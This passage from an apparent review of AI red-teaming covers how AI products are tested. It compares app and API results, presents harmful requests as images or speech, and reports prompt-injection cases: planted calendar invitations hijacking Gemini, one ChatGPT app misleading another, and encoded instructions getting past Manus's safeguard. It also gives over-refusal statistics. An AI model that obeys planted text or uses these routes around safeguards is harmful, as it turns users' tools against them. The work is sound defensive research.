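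ChatGPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, with slightly more harmful behaviour and fewer referrals to help in the app than through the API. But if we treat the two sets of conversations as independent, the difference in harmful behaviour is less than half its standard error, and the difference in referrals is about 1.3 times its standard error. With 14 conversations on each side, chance could easily have produced both. The study supports a real difference between the app and the API for ChatGPT-4o, but only a possible one for ChatGPT-5.

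The gap for ChatGPT-4o also changed during the conversation. The API version encouraged delusions and raised the emotional tone from the beginning, while the app started more cautiously. After about turn 15 they behaved much alike. Referrals to help in the app peaked at turn 4 and then declined, whereas ChatGPT-5's became more frequent towards the end. One research assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o in the app recommended professional help early on, then "switched and started to escalate rapidly" after about turn 7. A five-turn test would therefore have made the app look much more protective than it was for someone who kept talking. (Other studies of long conversations measure this kind of decline more directly.)

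The team compared its October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5's API with API results from the same 14 openings in August, soon after the model's release. In August, harmful behaviour was roughly ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, though the endpoint had the same name. If the team had tested the API in August and the app in October, it would have found a large difference between them that was actually due to the change over time.

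All these scores depend on judgement, and the graders often disagreed. The correlation between the two human graders was 0.41 across all behaviours. It was 0.68 for referrals to help, which are easy to recognise, but only 0.09 for harmful advice, so the separate figures for harmful advice are weak evidence. GPT-5 agreed with each human more closely than the humans agreed with each other. The main comparisons came out the same whichever grader the researchers used.

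### Sensitive questions and moderation

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, looked more directly at safeguards. During one week in October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the app and the API. These covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, and a mixed group that included violence and drugs. Judges then decided which reply in each pair was more moderated, meaning more filtered, cautious or evasive.

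The authors conclude that the apps consistently moderate more. Their own judges support this only weakly.

| Judge | Gemini: app more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: app more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The human annotators, who were co-authors and worked together, saw no difference in at least 90 of the 100 pairs for each product. GPT-4o's split of 18 to 9 for Gemini is not strong evidence of a difference, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time if neither route were stricter. Claude Haiku's figures are too lopsided to be due to chance, but its judgements on ChatGPT agreed with the humans' barely more often than random guesses would have. Lipphardt and colleagues also used a classifier trained to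 recognise moderated text. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's replies as moderated in the app and 26% through the API. For Gemini, the API figure was higher, at 89% compared with 78% in the app.

The app and the API also received slightly different inputs. The researchers added a sentence telling the model to act as an expert at responding to statements. They put it in the system prompt when using the API, but had to put it at the start of the user's message in the app. Models usually give more weight to a system prompt, so this difference alone could have changed some replies.

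More moderation does not necessarily make an app safer. One question asks what happened in Tiananmen Square, and an evasive answer to it protects nobody. The test also had no harmless questions for comparison, which the authors acknowledge they should have included, so it is hard to tell whether an app is cautious about dangerous subjects or just writes in a more guarded style. ChatGPT's replies were about twice as long in the app as through the API, which left more room for warnings, while Gemini's were shorter in the app.

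### The results side by side

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* covers a much larger sample of 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. It used the same kind of Reddit posts as Wang's flattery test and measured several forms of flattery separately. All four apps softened their criticism more than the corresponding APIs did. ChatGPT's app also accepted the user's description of the situation 30 percentage points more often than its API did. On the two-sided conflicts, DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the API, where it sided with both parties in 82% of pairs, compared with 43% in the app.

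| Study | What it measured | The app compared with the API |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy, bias and flattery in single questions | Usually worse |
| *LLM Spirals of Delusion* | Harmful and helpful behaviour over 20 turns | Better for ChatGPT-4o, perhaps worse for ChatGPT-5 |
| Lipphardt and colleagues | Moderation of sensitive questions | Probably more moderated, but judges disagreed |
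| *Social sycophancy differs across access modes* | Four kinds of flattery in single questions | More flattery for three of four products |

The studies agree that testing through the app instead of the API can change the result, but they disagree on which is safer, partly because they measured different things. An app can be better than the API at referring users to help, for example by adding a crisis hotline to its replies, and still flatter them more, because its designers want it to be both careful and friendly.

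The two studies that used the Reddit conflicts disagree about ChatGPT in a way that is harder to explain. Both tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and ChatGPT 5.3, and both found that Claude and Gemini sided with both parties more often in the app than through the API. ChatGPT did so 24 points more often in the app in the larger study, but 3 points less often in the study by Wang and colleagues, where the difference was too small to be reliable. Wang and colleagues used only 100 pairs, compared with 1,000 in the larger study, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The accounts, dates and exact instructions may also have differed. A result for "the ChatGPT app" may therefore hold only for the version and type of account that the researchers tested.

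### What API tests can still show

Despite these gaps, API results are a reasonable guide to large differences between models, though a poor guide to small ones. On factual knowledge, the seven systems ranked in almost the same order on the API as in the app. In the 20-turn conversations, ChatGPT-4o showed 3.3 times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5 in the app and 6.5 times as much on the API.

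The API also removes most of the product's layers, so testers can study the model under controlled conditions and change one setting at a time. Wang's experiments with system prompts would have been impossible in the app. The larger flattery study criticises the field's reliance on APIs but still accepts that such tests give "scalable and experimentally controlled evidence about model behavior". A developer planning to build a new service on the same API needs this evidence more than a score from someone else's app.

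A successful attack through the API is therefore more useful to a red team than a failed one. It gives testers a promising lead to try in the app, where a filter may or may not stop it. An attack that fails through the API may still work in the app, because the app's instructions or memory can introduce a problem. Even so, the clean API result is the one a company would most like to quote. A sensible plan is to search widely through the API, where attempts take little effort, then repeat the successful attacks and a sample of the failed ones in the app.

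### One name, possibly two models

An API test isolates the app's model only if the app and the API use the same model. The main confound in every study described here is that they may not. Companies save many versions of a trained network, called checkpoints, and may release several under one public name. If the app and the API serve different checkpoints, a paired test compares two models as well as two routes.

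The 20-turn study had better grounds than most for assuming that the API matched the app, because OpenAI's documentation described the ChatGPT-5 endpoint as pointing to the version then used in ChatGPT. But the researchers note that the two could still differ in later training, filters, or the numerical precision at which OpenAI runs the model. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5 or a reasoning model, and the researchers saw no sign that the API did this. Some of the help that "ChatGPT-4o" offered in the app may therefore have come from a different model.

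The reversal between August and October shows how large such an effect could be. A change behind one endpoint altered ChatGPT-5's behaviour far more than switching from the API to the app did in October. A gap between the routes can also change over time. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found Grok's web and API answers close together on one date and far apart on another.

How much this matters depends on the claim. The cause of the gap is irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether an API score predicts what customers will see, because customers get whatever checkpoint the app uses. But anyone who blames the gap on the app's system prompt or filters needs to know that the app and the API used the same model. Wang and colleagues therefore avoid attributing the gap to any one layer. A company's own red team can look up which checkpoint produced each reply. Outsiders could do the same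 if apps displayed an exact version identifier with every answer.

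## Matched requests that are typed, spoken or uploaded

A user can type a request into an assistant app, upload it as a photo or PDF, or say it aloud in voice mode. If the app refuses the typed version but grants one of the others, the user can get around its safeguards without changing the request. Red teamers look for these gaps by sending the same request in several forms. The user is the attacker in these tests, whereas in indirect prompt injection a third party plants the document. The tests cover only forbidden answers given in writing or speech, because image generators need separate tests.

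### Why the form of a request might matter

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of harmful requests. If most of the examples are text, the model may react more strongly to harmful words than to a harmful picture. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence for this by measuring attention, roughly how much weight a model gives each piece of its input, in the layers involved in refusal. When models refused openly harmful text, the harmful words received 16.2% of the attention that went to text. When the harm was in a picture and the models failed to refuse, the harmful parts received only 3.0% of the attention that went to the image. The comparison is rough because models usually divide a picture into many small pieces, so even an important part may get a small share.

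The product around the model can create further gaps. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three layers that can stop a request: a classifier run by the provider, the model's own refusal, and an output filter. With Claude Opus 5, the provider's classifier stopped 18.6% of 97 harmful requests. If a classifier reads only the message box, it will miss a request written in a photograph. It will also miss one in a PDF if the parser extracts the text after the check. A company might also check only part of a long file to save time, so a request on page 90 would reach the model unchecked. Outsiders can seldom confirm whether a product has these gaps, because companies rarely publish the order of these steps.

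Voice modes come in two designs, and ChatGPT has used both. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), its Standard Voice Mode transcribed the user's speech, sent the text to a language model and converted the answer back to audio. Advanced Voice Mode used a single model that took in and produced audio. In the first design, the safeguards work from a transcript, which loses the speaker's tone and may be wrong if the software mistranscribes an accent. An error could disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look harmful. In the second design, a text filter may have no transcript to check before the model starts to answer.

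### Counting the pairs that change

In a matched-request test, the tester presents each request in two forms and measures the difference in refusal rate. Suppose a tester types 100 forbidden requests into an app, then uploads each one as a picture of its text. If the app refuses 80 of the typed requests and 65 of the pictures, the difference is 15 percentage points.

| | Refused as a picture | Granted as a picture | Total |
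|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when typed | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Granted when typed | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The outcome changed for 25 requests, 20 in the attacker's favour and 5 against. If the form made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time (the exact McNemar test). The same 15-point difference could also come from 35 changes in one direction and 20 in the other, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Testers therefore need to report both counts as well as the difference.

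The table also shows that an attacker benefits from trying both forms. Of the 100 requests, 20 are answered when typed and 35 when sent as pictures, but an attacker who tries both gets 40 answered.

Some matched pairs would get different responses even if the tester typed the request both times, and typing the requests a second time shows how many. The tester also needs a third version, typed with an irrelevant picture attached, to tell whether the app reacted to the words being in a picture or to the presence of any picture.

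### Requests moved into images

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a variety of techniques on the vision model in Microsoft's case, described earlier, and concluded that it was much more vulnerable to requests laid over an image than to typed ones. They attributed this gap to insufficient safety training. They don't name the model or give any rates. The case shows that such a gap can exist, but not how large or common it is.

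*MMAligner* (2026) tested newer models on the same set of unsafe requests, presented as text alone and as a combination of text and image. With the image, the refusal rate fell by 26 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, by 22 for Gemini-3-Flash, and by an average of 32 for four open models, which anyone can download and run.

Moving part of a request into a picture could make the request vaguer, so the researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash whether the two versions had the same intent. Both answered yes for at least 97% of the unsafe requests. These two models were among those that refused less often, so they could apparently recognise the intent when asked and still answer the request.

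The kind of image also matters. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten vision models and found that refusal depended mainly on the typed query. Five refused more than 90% of harmful typed requests, whatever image came with them. When the typed query was neutral and the harm was in the image, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for natural pictures and from 61% to 100% for pictures of harmful text. The researchers think the models read the words in a picture and then respond much as they would to typed words. These models would often refuse a photographed request just as they would a typed one, which makes the weakness in Microsoft's case look less universal.

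All three sources report tests of models rather than apps, so they don't show whether the filters in an app like ChatGPT would have caught the requests that got through.

### The effect of a blank image

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, isolated the effect of attaching an image. They sent requests as text alone, then sent the same text with a blank white image attached. They tested four commercial models through APIs, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests that sounded harmful.

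| Model | Harmless requests refused: text only, with blank image | Harmful requests answered: text only, with blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12%, 63% | 18%, 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12%, 46% | 6%, 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11%, 34% | 11%, 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16%, 13% | 14%, 13% |

For three of the models, adding a blank image made refusal much more likely. The image had little effect on plainly neutral instructions, except with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which refused 14% of them with the image and 1% without it. With Claude, the image changed the outcome of 18 harmful requests, all from an answer to a refusal or a harmless reply. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it prevented six harmful answers and caused five, so the one-point difference is consistent with chance.

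Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a blank black image than with a blank white one. This difference wouldn't be expected if the model had only learned that people attach images more often when they ask about risky subjects. Telling the models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in refusals caused by attaching one. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more often even when the system prompt mentioned an attached file and there was none.

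Attaching an image can also make a model less cautious. With Pixtral-12B, an open model, the blank image raised the share of harmful requests answered from 48% to 81%. With Qwen3-VL-8B, another open model, attaching an image instead raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by about 30 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B on their own servers with no filter around it, so that increase came from the model itself.

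A test that moves a request into an image therefore combines at least two effects, which can cancel out. The harmful words may be harder for the model to detect, but the attachment may make the model more likely to refuse. The study shows no consistent direction for the overall effect that a tester could assume for a newer model, and the commercial models it tested are several versions old.

### Uploaded documents

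There seems to be no published matched test of PDFs or office files on a live assistant, even though people commonly upload them. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) covers a related problem, the discrepancies that arise when software converts office documents for a model.

A red team could fill the gap by sending each request in four forms: typed, in a PDF with selectable text, in a scan with no text layer, and near the end of a long document. If only the scan got through, the likely cause would be a filter that reads extracted text but not images of text. If only the long document got through, the app might be checking just part of the file, or the model might be overlooking the request in so much text. The testers could tell which by sending the same long text to the model through the API. An app may also turn a long pasted message into an attachment, as one did in the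 paired tests of app and API, so the testers would have to check that the "typed" version was not uploaded as a file.

### Spoken requests

The best evidence so far suggests that models refuse plainly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of audio models with the same material as text, clean speech, and speech with varied speakers and background sounds. The material included more than 8,700 plainly harmful items in English and Chinese. Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech, at 92.1% compared with 82.5% for English text. Jailbreaks also worked better in text, where the models tended to give longer and more detailed unsafe answers. The paper did not test any consumer voice apps.

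The exception was secret information, such as account numbers and software passwords. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed it in 24% of typed cases and 78% of clean spoken ones, while the open models disclosed slightly less in clean speech than in text. Whether these disclosures are serious is debatable, because the test counts it as a failure when the model repeats a number the user has just supplied and asked it to format, which many users would consider good service.

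Smaller studies also do not show that models are generally weaker against spoken requests. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found small differences in opposite directions for two open models, with Phi4 giving more toxic answers to speech and Qwen2 to text. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports that the developers' own voice model refused all 520 harmful requests in synthetic speech, but the model had been trained on spoken safety examples and the requests used no jailbreaks. Averages can also hide differences between types of harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that most models gave unsafe answers to spoken requests more often when the harm was psychological or related to privacy than when it was physical or financial.

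Accents remain largely untested. To keep the spoken and typed versions equivalent, Wang, Liu and colleagues discarded any synthetic clip in which transcription software got more than 5% of the words wrong. This rule removed 9.2% of clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English. It makes the comparison fairer, but it also excludes the recordings in which an accent would have altered the transcript.

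Speech can also carry a second request. The same researchers hid an unsafe instruction behind a harmless foreground voice. Depending on the model, 47% to 82% of the unsafe answers in this test were to instructions that the model handled safely when they were played alone.

A request can be harmless as text but call for caution because of the speaker's voice. When requests for advice suited to an adult, such as how to use a power drill, came in a child's voice, GPT-4o-Audio answered directly every time. The best audio model took the child's age into account in 49% of cases. Text models did so in 92.5% of cases when the researchers wrote out that the speaker was a child, so an unclear rule about children does not explain most of the audio models' failures. A filter that reads only the transcript could not detect these failures, because the transcript leaves out the voice.

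### A test of live voice modes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, tested consumer apps, although their imaginary user was someone in distress rather than an attacker. In July 2026 they gave Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok a 120-word account of a fight that had left the speaker injured. They typed it into each app, played recordings by ten speakers to its voice mode, and sent audio through an API. Claude's API did not accept audio, so they gave Claude a transcript and measurements of the voice instead. They ran each combination 30 times and counted the replies that told the user to get medical care.

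| Assistant | Typed in the app | Spoken in the app | Voice input by API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Gemini | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| GPT | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| Grok | 30 | 10 | 30 |

A fall from 30 to 25 is borderline evidence by itself, since chance would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time. Grok's fall to 10 is far too large to be chance, and all four assistants changed in the same direction. A red team that relied on the API would have missed the problem. The API used different models from the apps, though, so the cause could be the model, the app's instructions or something else.

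Spoken answers are usually shorter, which might explain the missing advice. Lee and colleagues argue that length is not the whole explanation because GPT's spoken and typed replies had similar median lengths (113 and 118 words). But GPT's spoken replies had a median of 140 words when they included medical advice and only 26 when they didn't. The researchers suggest that the model produces a short reply and omits the advice together, but a length limit on some replies would produce the same pattern. Their GPT results also came from a task-oriented version of ChatGPT instead of the standard chat.

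Voice mode wasn't less protective in every way. GPT asked about the user's safety or injuries more often in spoken conversations (15) than in typed ones (4), while Gemini asked less often in spoken conversations (8) than in typed ones (28). The study used a single story in one language. It measured whether assistants volunteered advice, so it doesn't show whether a voice mode would grant a dangerous request that the typed app refuses. Testing that would require the same live setup with recordings of forbidden requests.

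### What developers report

Companies publish safety results for image input in the system cards or model cards that accompany a model's release, but seldom in a form that can be compared with results for text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of forbidden requests that combine text and images. Astra generally gave safe answers more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test did not repeat typed requests in another form, so it doesn't measure what an attacker would gain by switching forms.

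OpenAI runs its main content-safety benchmarks without the product's other safeguards. If the image test was run the same way, ChatGPT may do better than the results suggest. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt.

Google DeepMind's model cards report how an automated score for policy violations changed between versions, where lower is better. In the *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card*, the score improved by 1.2 points for text input and 21.7 for image input compared with the previous Flash-Lite. *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* reports that the next model in the series improved by 8.1 points for text and not at all for images. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* reports an improvement of 3.9 points for text and none for images. Text safety can therefore improve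 without image safety improving. The cards give changes instead of absolute scores, so they don't show which input is weaker.

Even less information is available on speech. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) covers a model built for live voice conversation and gives figures for its reasoning and tool use. On content safety, it lists Google's policies and the types of evaluation but gives no results.

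### The cost of stricter filters

If a company makes its product stricter about files and recordings, the product will also refuse more of the harmless ones. People have ordinary reasons to upload a photograph of a wound, a police report for a court case or a school worksheet on genocide. Published refusal rates for such files are hard to find, so most of the evidence on mistaken refusals comes from typed requests.

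That evidence depends heavily on the requests chosen. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that current models refused under 3% of harmless requests in XSTest, an established test of over-refusal, but between 15% and 45% in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. Professionals can encounter over-refusal too. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer systems against attack. Models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. Medical records and criminal indictments also contain many alarming words, and a filter that reacts to vocabulary would probably treat them the same way.

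*AOR-Bench* (2026) points out that background sound can reveal a legitimate reason for a spoken request that seems harmful. A stricter filter that checks only the transcript would refuse the request anyway. In text, Google acknowledges that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made slightly more unjustified refusals than its predecessor because it was more cautious on sensitive subjects.

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for how many times more damage a harmful answer must do than a mistaken refusal for extra caution to be worthwhile. This break-even factor is (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of requests that are harmful, multiplied by the rise in harmless requests refused and divided by the fall in harmful requests answered. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the blank image caused 51 more refusals per 100 harmless but sensitive requests and prevented 18 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests. If one sensitive-sounding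 request in 100 is harmful, the factor is 99 × 51/18, or about 280, so the added caution would be worthwhile only if one harmful answer did more damage than 280 mistaken refusals. Instructions for a weapon may do that much damage, but a rude joke hardly would. A red team that uploaded only harmful requests would have recorded the 18 prevented answers and missed the added refusals.

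## Case reports of attacks on live assistants

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker targets an assistant's user without using the assistant. The attacker can reach it by emailing the user, sharing a file with her or publishing an app that she connects. Much of what outsiders know about such attacks on live products comes from case reports, in which researchers attack a product, record what happens and usually tell its maker before publishing.

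### Calendar invitations that took over Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant, all built on Google's Gemini models. The attacker needs only the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, or an email with instructions in its subject line. The attack starts only when the victim asks the assistant an ordinary question, such as what meetings are scheduled this week. The assistant then fetches the titles or subject lines, and the model treats the planted text as instructions.

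The paper describes 14 scenarios in five classes and grades the risk of each.

| Class | Scenarios and risk grades |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning, which affects the current conversation | Abusive messages (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning, which affects later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse, in which the calendar tool turns against its owner | Deleting or adding events (medium) |
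| Automatic agent invocation, in which calendar text sets off another of the assistant's tools | Opening windows (critical), switching on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation, in which the assistant starts another app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming her video through Zoom (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), spreading a worm (critical) |

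Google had tried to stop one tool from triggering another. A central model decided which tools to run, and the calendar tool could not start the home controls itself. But the calendar tool had to return its results, including the planted text, to the central model. In the demonstrations, the central model opened the windows after the user thanked the assistant for reading out her events. The attacks that started other apps worked only on Android, because they relied on the permissions Android gives an assistant.

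The researchers ran every test on their own accounts, so the attacks affected their own data and surroundings. They say they demonstrated all 14 scenarios, but the paper describes demonstrations of slightly fewer. The disinformation scenario comes from an earlier blog post, and phishing and the worm are presented as possible uses of the same technique. Some demonstrations were milder than their labels suggest. The email theft, for example, sent the attacker only the subject line of one message. The paper gives no success rates.

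### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and his co-authors adapted a method that carmakers use to assess cybersecurity risk. They rated the possible damage to the victim's money, daily life, safety and privacy on a five-step scale from negligible to critical, and took the worst of the four ratings as the impact. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks.

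Opening the windows shows how this works. The researchers rated the financial damage negligible and the disruption minor, because the user can simply close the windows again. They rated the danger to safety severe, because a burglar could climb in, and the loss of privacy critical, because someone could photograph her at home. The impact is therefore critical. The likelihood comes from these scores:

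| Factor | What the attack needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | 3 |
| Expertise | A computing degree or similar skill | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | None in particular | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User interaction | A question that people ask often | 2 |

The average is 15/6, or 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". In the risk matrix, a very likely attack with a critical impact is a critical risk. Deleting a calendar event is just as likely but has only a minor impact, so it is a medium risk.

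The grades are sensitive to small changes. If the window attack took a specialist with a doctorate in AI, the expertise score would fall to 1, the average to 2.33 and the risk to "very high". More importantly, "very likely" here means that the attack is easy to mount, since none of the six factors measures how often it works or how many people attempt it.

Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but they list ten such threats out of 14, which is 71%. The 73% may come from counting the Zoom attack twice, because they ran it both by invitation and by email, which would give 11 out of 15.

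### Google's response

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes, met them in March and supplied a statement for the paper in June. It had added confirmation requests before sensitive actions (which help only if people read them), stricter treatment of suspicious links, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google says it deployed these defences to all users before the paper came out, and that its staff reran the original attacks and many variations. In the short version of its statement, Google still calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them working.

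The paper also estimates that mitigation would reduce every risk to between very low and medium. The researchers assume that an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of expensive processors, knowledge of how the defences work and months of preparation to get past a full set of defences. Under these assumptions, the average likelihood score falls to 7/6, or 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely", and the window attack becomes a medium risk.

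This estimate applies to defences that the researchers proposed, which only partly overlap with those Google installed, so it is not a test of Google's repairs. It also depends on the researchers' guess about what an attacker would need. The direct evidence that the repairs work is Google's account of its own internal testing.

### Why connecting an assistant creates the fault

Most of the parts in the window attack did what their designers intended. Google Calendar accepts invitations from other people because users want to receive them. The assistant read out event titles because the user asked for them, and the home controls opened the windows on command. The attacker could write a title but had no access to the windows. The assistant had the user's permission to both read the title and open the windows.

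The weak point in a connected assistant is the model, which may obey text it was only meant to read, as in the earlier example of the scammer's email. Each new connection gives outsiders another place to put text or the assistant another action to perform with the user's permissions, and often both. Filters and training reduce the danger, but Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, a post from Google's AI security team, concedes that this is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

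According to a 2026 Menlo report quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers have given AI agents access to their email, 27% to their calendars and 20% to financial accounts.

### One ChatGPT app misdirecting another

The attacker can also be an app developer. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to apps from other companies in October 2025, and the app catalogue grew from 122 apps in December to 888 the following May. Every connected app shares the same conversation, so a user who connects a flight app and a calendar app can ask ChatGPT to find a flight and add it to her calendar.

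In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) found that an app can use the shared conversation to mislead ChatGPT about what the user wants from another app. OpenAI lets apps post follow-up messages into the conversation, for example to ask the model to summarise results, and 75 of the 888 apps do so. The researchers built a sightseeing app that gave the user a genuine list of sights in Tokyo but also posted a message claiming that she was going to Osaka. When she later asked for a hotel, ChatGPT told a separate hotel app to search in Osaka. In a second version, the message got ChatGPT to use the hotel app before she had asked for a hotel.

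The team tried both versions on six ChatGPT models, in several new conversations each. All six were vulnerable, though the attack on GPT 5.2 Thinking required a reworded message. The researchers reported that the attacks worked but not how many attempts failed. They wrote both apps and never published them, so the study does not show that the malicious one would have passed OpenAI's review. They argue that review offers limited protection, because an app can fetch the text of its messages from its own server after OpenAI has approved it.

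They also found two settings missing from OpenAI's documentation. One gives an app's message the same priority as a system prompt, and the other hides the message from the user. They found no outside app that used either setting, and the basic attack works without them.

Testing the parts separately would miss this fault. The hotel app returns correct results for whatever city the model requests. The sightseeing app correctly answers the question it is sent, and its extra message does no damage until there is a hotel search to misdirect. Without apps, the model never receives such a message. To find the fault, a tester has to connect both apps in one conversation and make the requests in the right order. With 888 apps there are about 394,000 possible pairs, so nobody is likely to test them all. The model is also partly at fault because it treats the message as true, and a tester who already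 knew what to look for could reconstruct the conversation through the API.

Wang, Jha and Lin compare ChatGPT to the "confused deputy", an older security failure in which an attacker tricks a program into using authority the attacker lacks. Phones limit this danger by keeping apps apart. The operating system checks which app sent a message and whether that app has permission, and it can deliver the message without interpreting it. ChatGPT's model has to read an app's message to handle it, so the message can influence the component that should be checking it. The researchers therefore think that even strict separation between apps would reduce the risk but not remove it.

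The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI ruled it out of scope for its bounty program, which treated prompt injection as a matter of model behaviour rather than a flaw in the platform. Follow-up messages and the undocumented settings were still available to every app in May. The researchers want OpenAI to remove those settings immediately, which would not harm ordinary apps, and to show users which app wrote each message. Attacks can also come through an app's description of its own tools, since GPT 5.5 Thinking followed instructions placed there.

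### Other disclosures and repairs

Researchers have found similar flaws in other companies' assistants. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a chain of flaws that the security firm Varonis found in Copilot. Malicious links and instructions planted in Copilot's memory could make it leak sensitive data. By 19 August 2026, Microsoft had fixed the problem on its own servers, and the flaw was listed as CVE-2026-24301 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

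Rovo, an assistant made by the business-software company Atlassian, had a flaw that let attackers extract company data with a single crafted link. Atlassian had fixed it by 10 August, according to *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026). PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a different attack on Rovo that needed no click from the user and bypassed an organisation's limits on web searches.

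The security firm Salt Labs tested Manus, an agent that can read a user's Gmail, by sending it an email with hidden instructions. Manus warned the user about them, but the testers noticed that it had begun to follow them and stopped only when a safeguard detected the danger. They tried several ways of disguising the instructions until an obscure encoding worked. While trying to decode the instructions, Manus ran the code they contained, which was harmless, and warned the user afterwards. TechRadar reports that the flaw has since been patched. Nassi and colleagues assume that a well-defended assistant would take months and a cluster of processors to defeat. Salt Labs attacked a different product with different defences, but its success through trial and error is a reason to doubt that assumption.

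AI browsers, which read web pages and act on them for the user, have the same problem. *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data* (Harper, 2026) describes an attack that draws the browser's agent into a "game" it can win only by breaking its safety rules.

OpenAI did fix another reported flaw in ChatGPT. When ChatGPT runs code, it uses a container, a closed workspace that should have no contact with those of other customers. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, Check Point found that containers from different accounts could pass data to one another through a shared internal service. An attacker who got the victim to use a prepared prompt or shared conversation could send instructions in and get stolen data out. In the demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved data from the victim's Gmail while answering her question normally.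 This attack also relied on prompt injection, but it used a conventional software fault that engineers could remove without redesigning ChatGPT. The shared conversation between apps is harder to change because it makes the apps useful together.

### What a case report proves

A case report proves that a failure was possible with a particular product and setup on a particular date, which can be enough to settle an argument. For example, Nassi and colleagues used a few successful attacks with simple invitations to refute the belief that attacking a live assistant takes specialist skill, expensive equipment or inside knowledge.

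The same successes are weak evidence of how often the attacks work, because a researcher who repeats a rarely successful attack enough times will probably get one success to film. The rate also depends on users' settings. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The researchers think most people keep the default, but they did not measure this. An attack with a low success rate could still do harm, since an attacker can send an invitation to another thousand people with almost no extra effort.

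The published cases are also a selective sample, because researchers seldom write up the assistants they failed to break and many of the reports come from firms that sell protection. For example, Adversa AI, which sells AI red teaming, reports in *Grok chat history leak* (2026) that encrypted instructions made Grok reveal users' entire chat histories without a click. The finding may still be true, but the company's commercial interest makes independent confirmation more valuable.

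Google's and Microsoft's repairs partly confirm the researchers' accounts, because a maker has little reason to fix a flaw it can't reproduce. The absence of a repair is harder to interpret. OpenAI's ruling on the app attack depended on which flaws its bounty program covers, so it isn't evidence that the attack fails. Once a maker has changed its product, outsiders can rerun the attack to see whether the repair holds, but they can no longer measure how often the attack worked before the repair.

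### Whether criminals use these attacks

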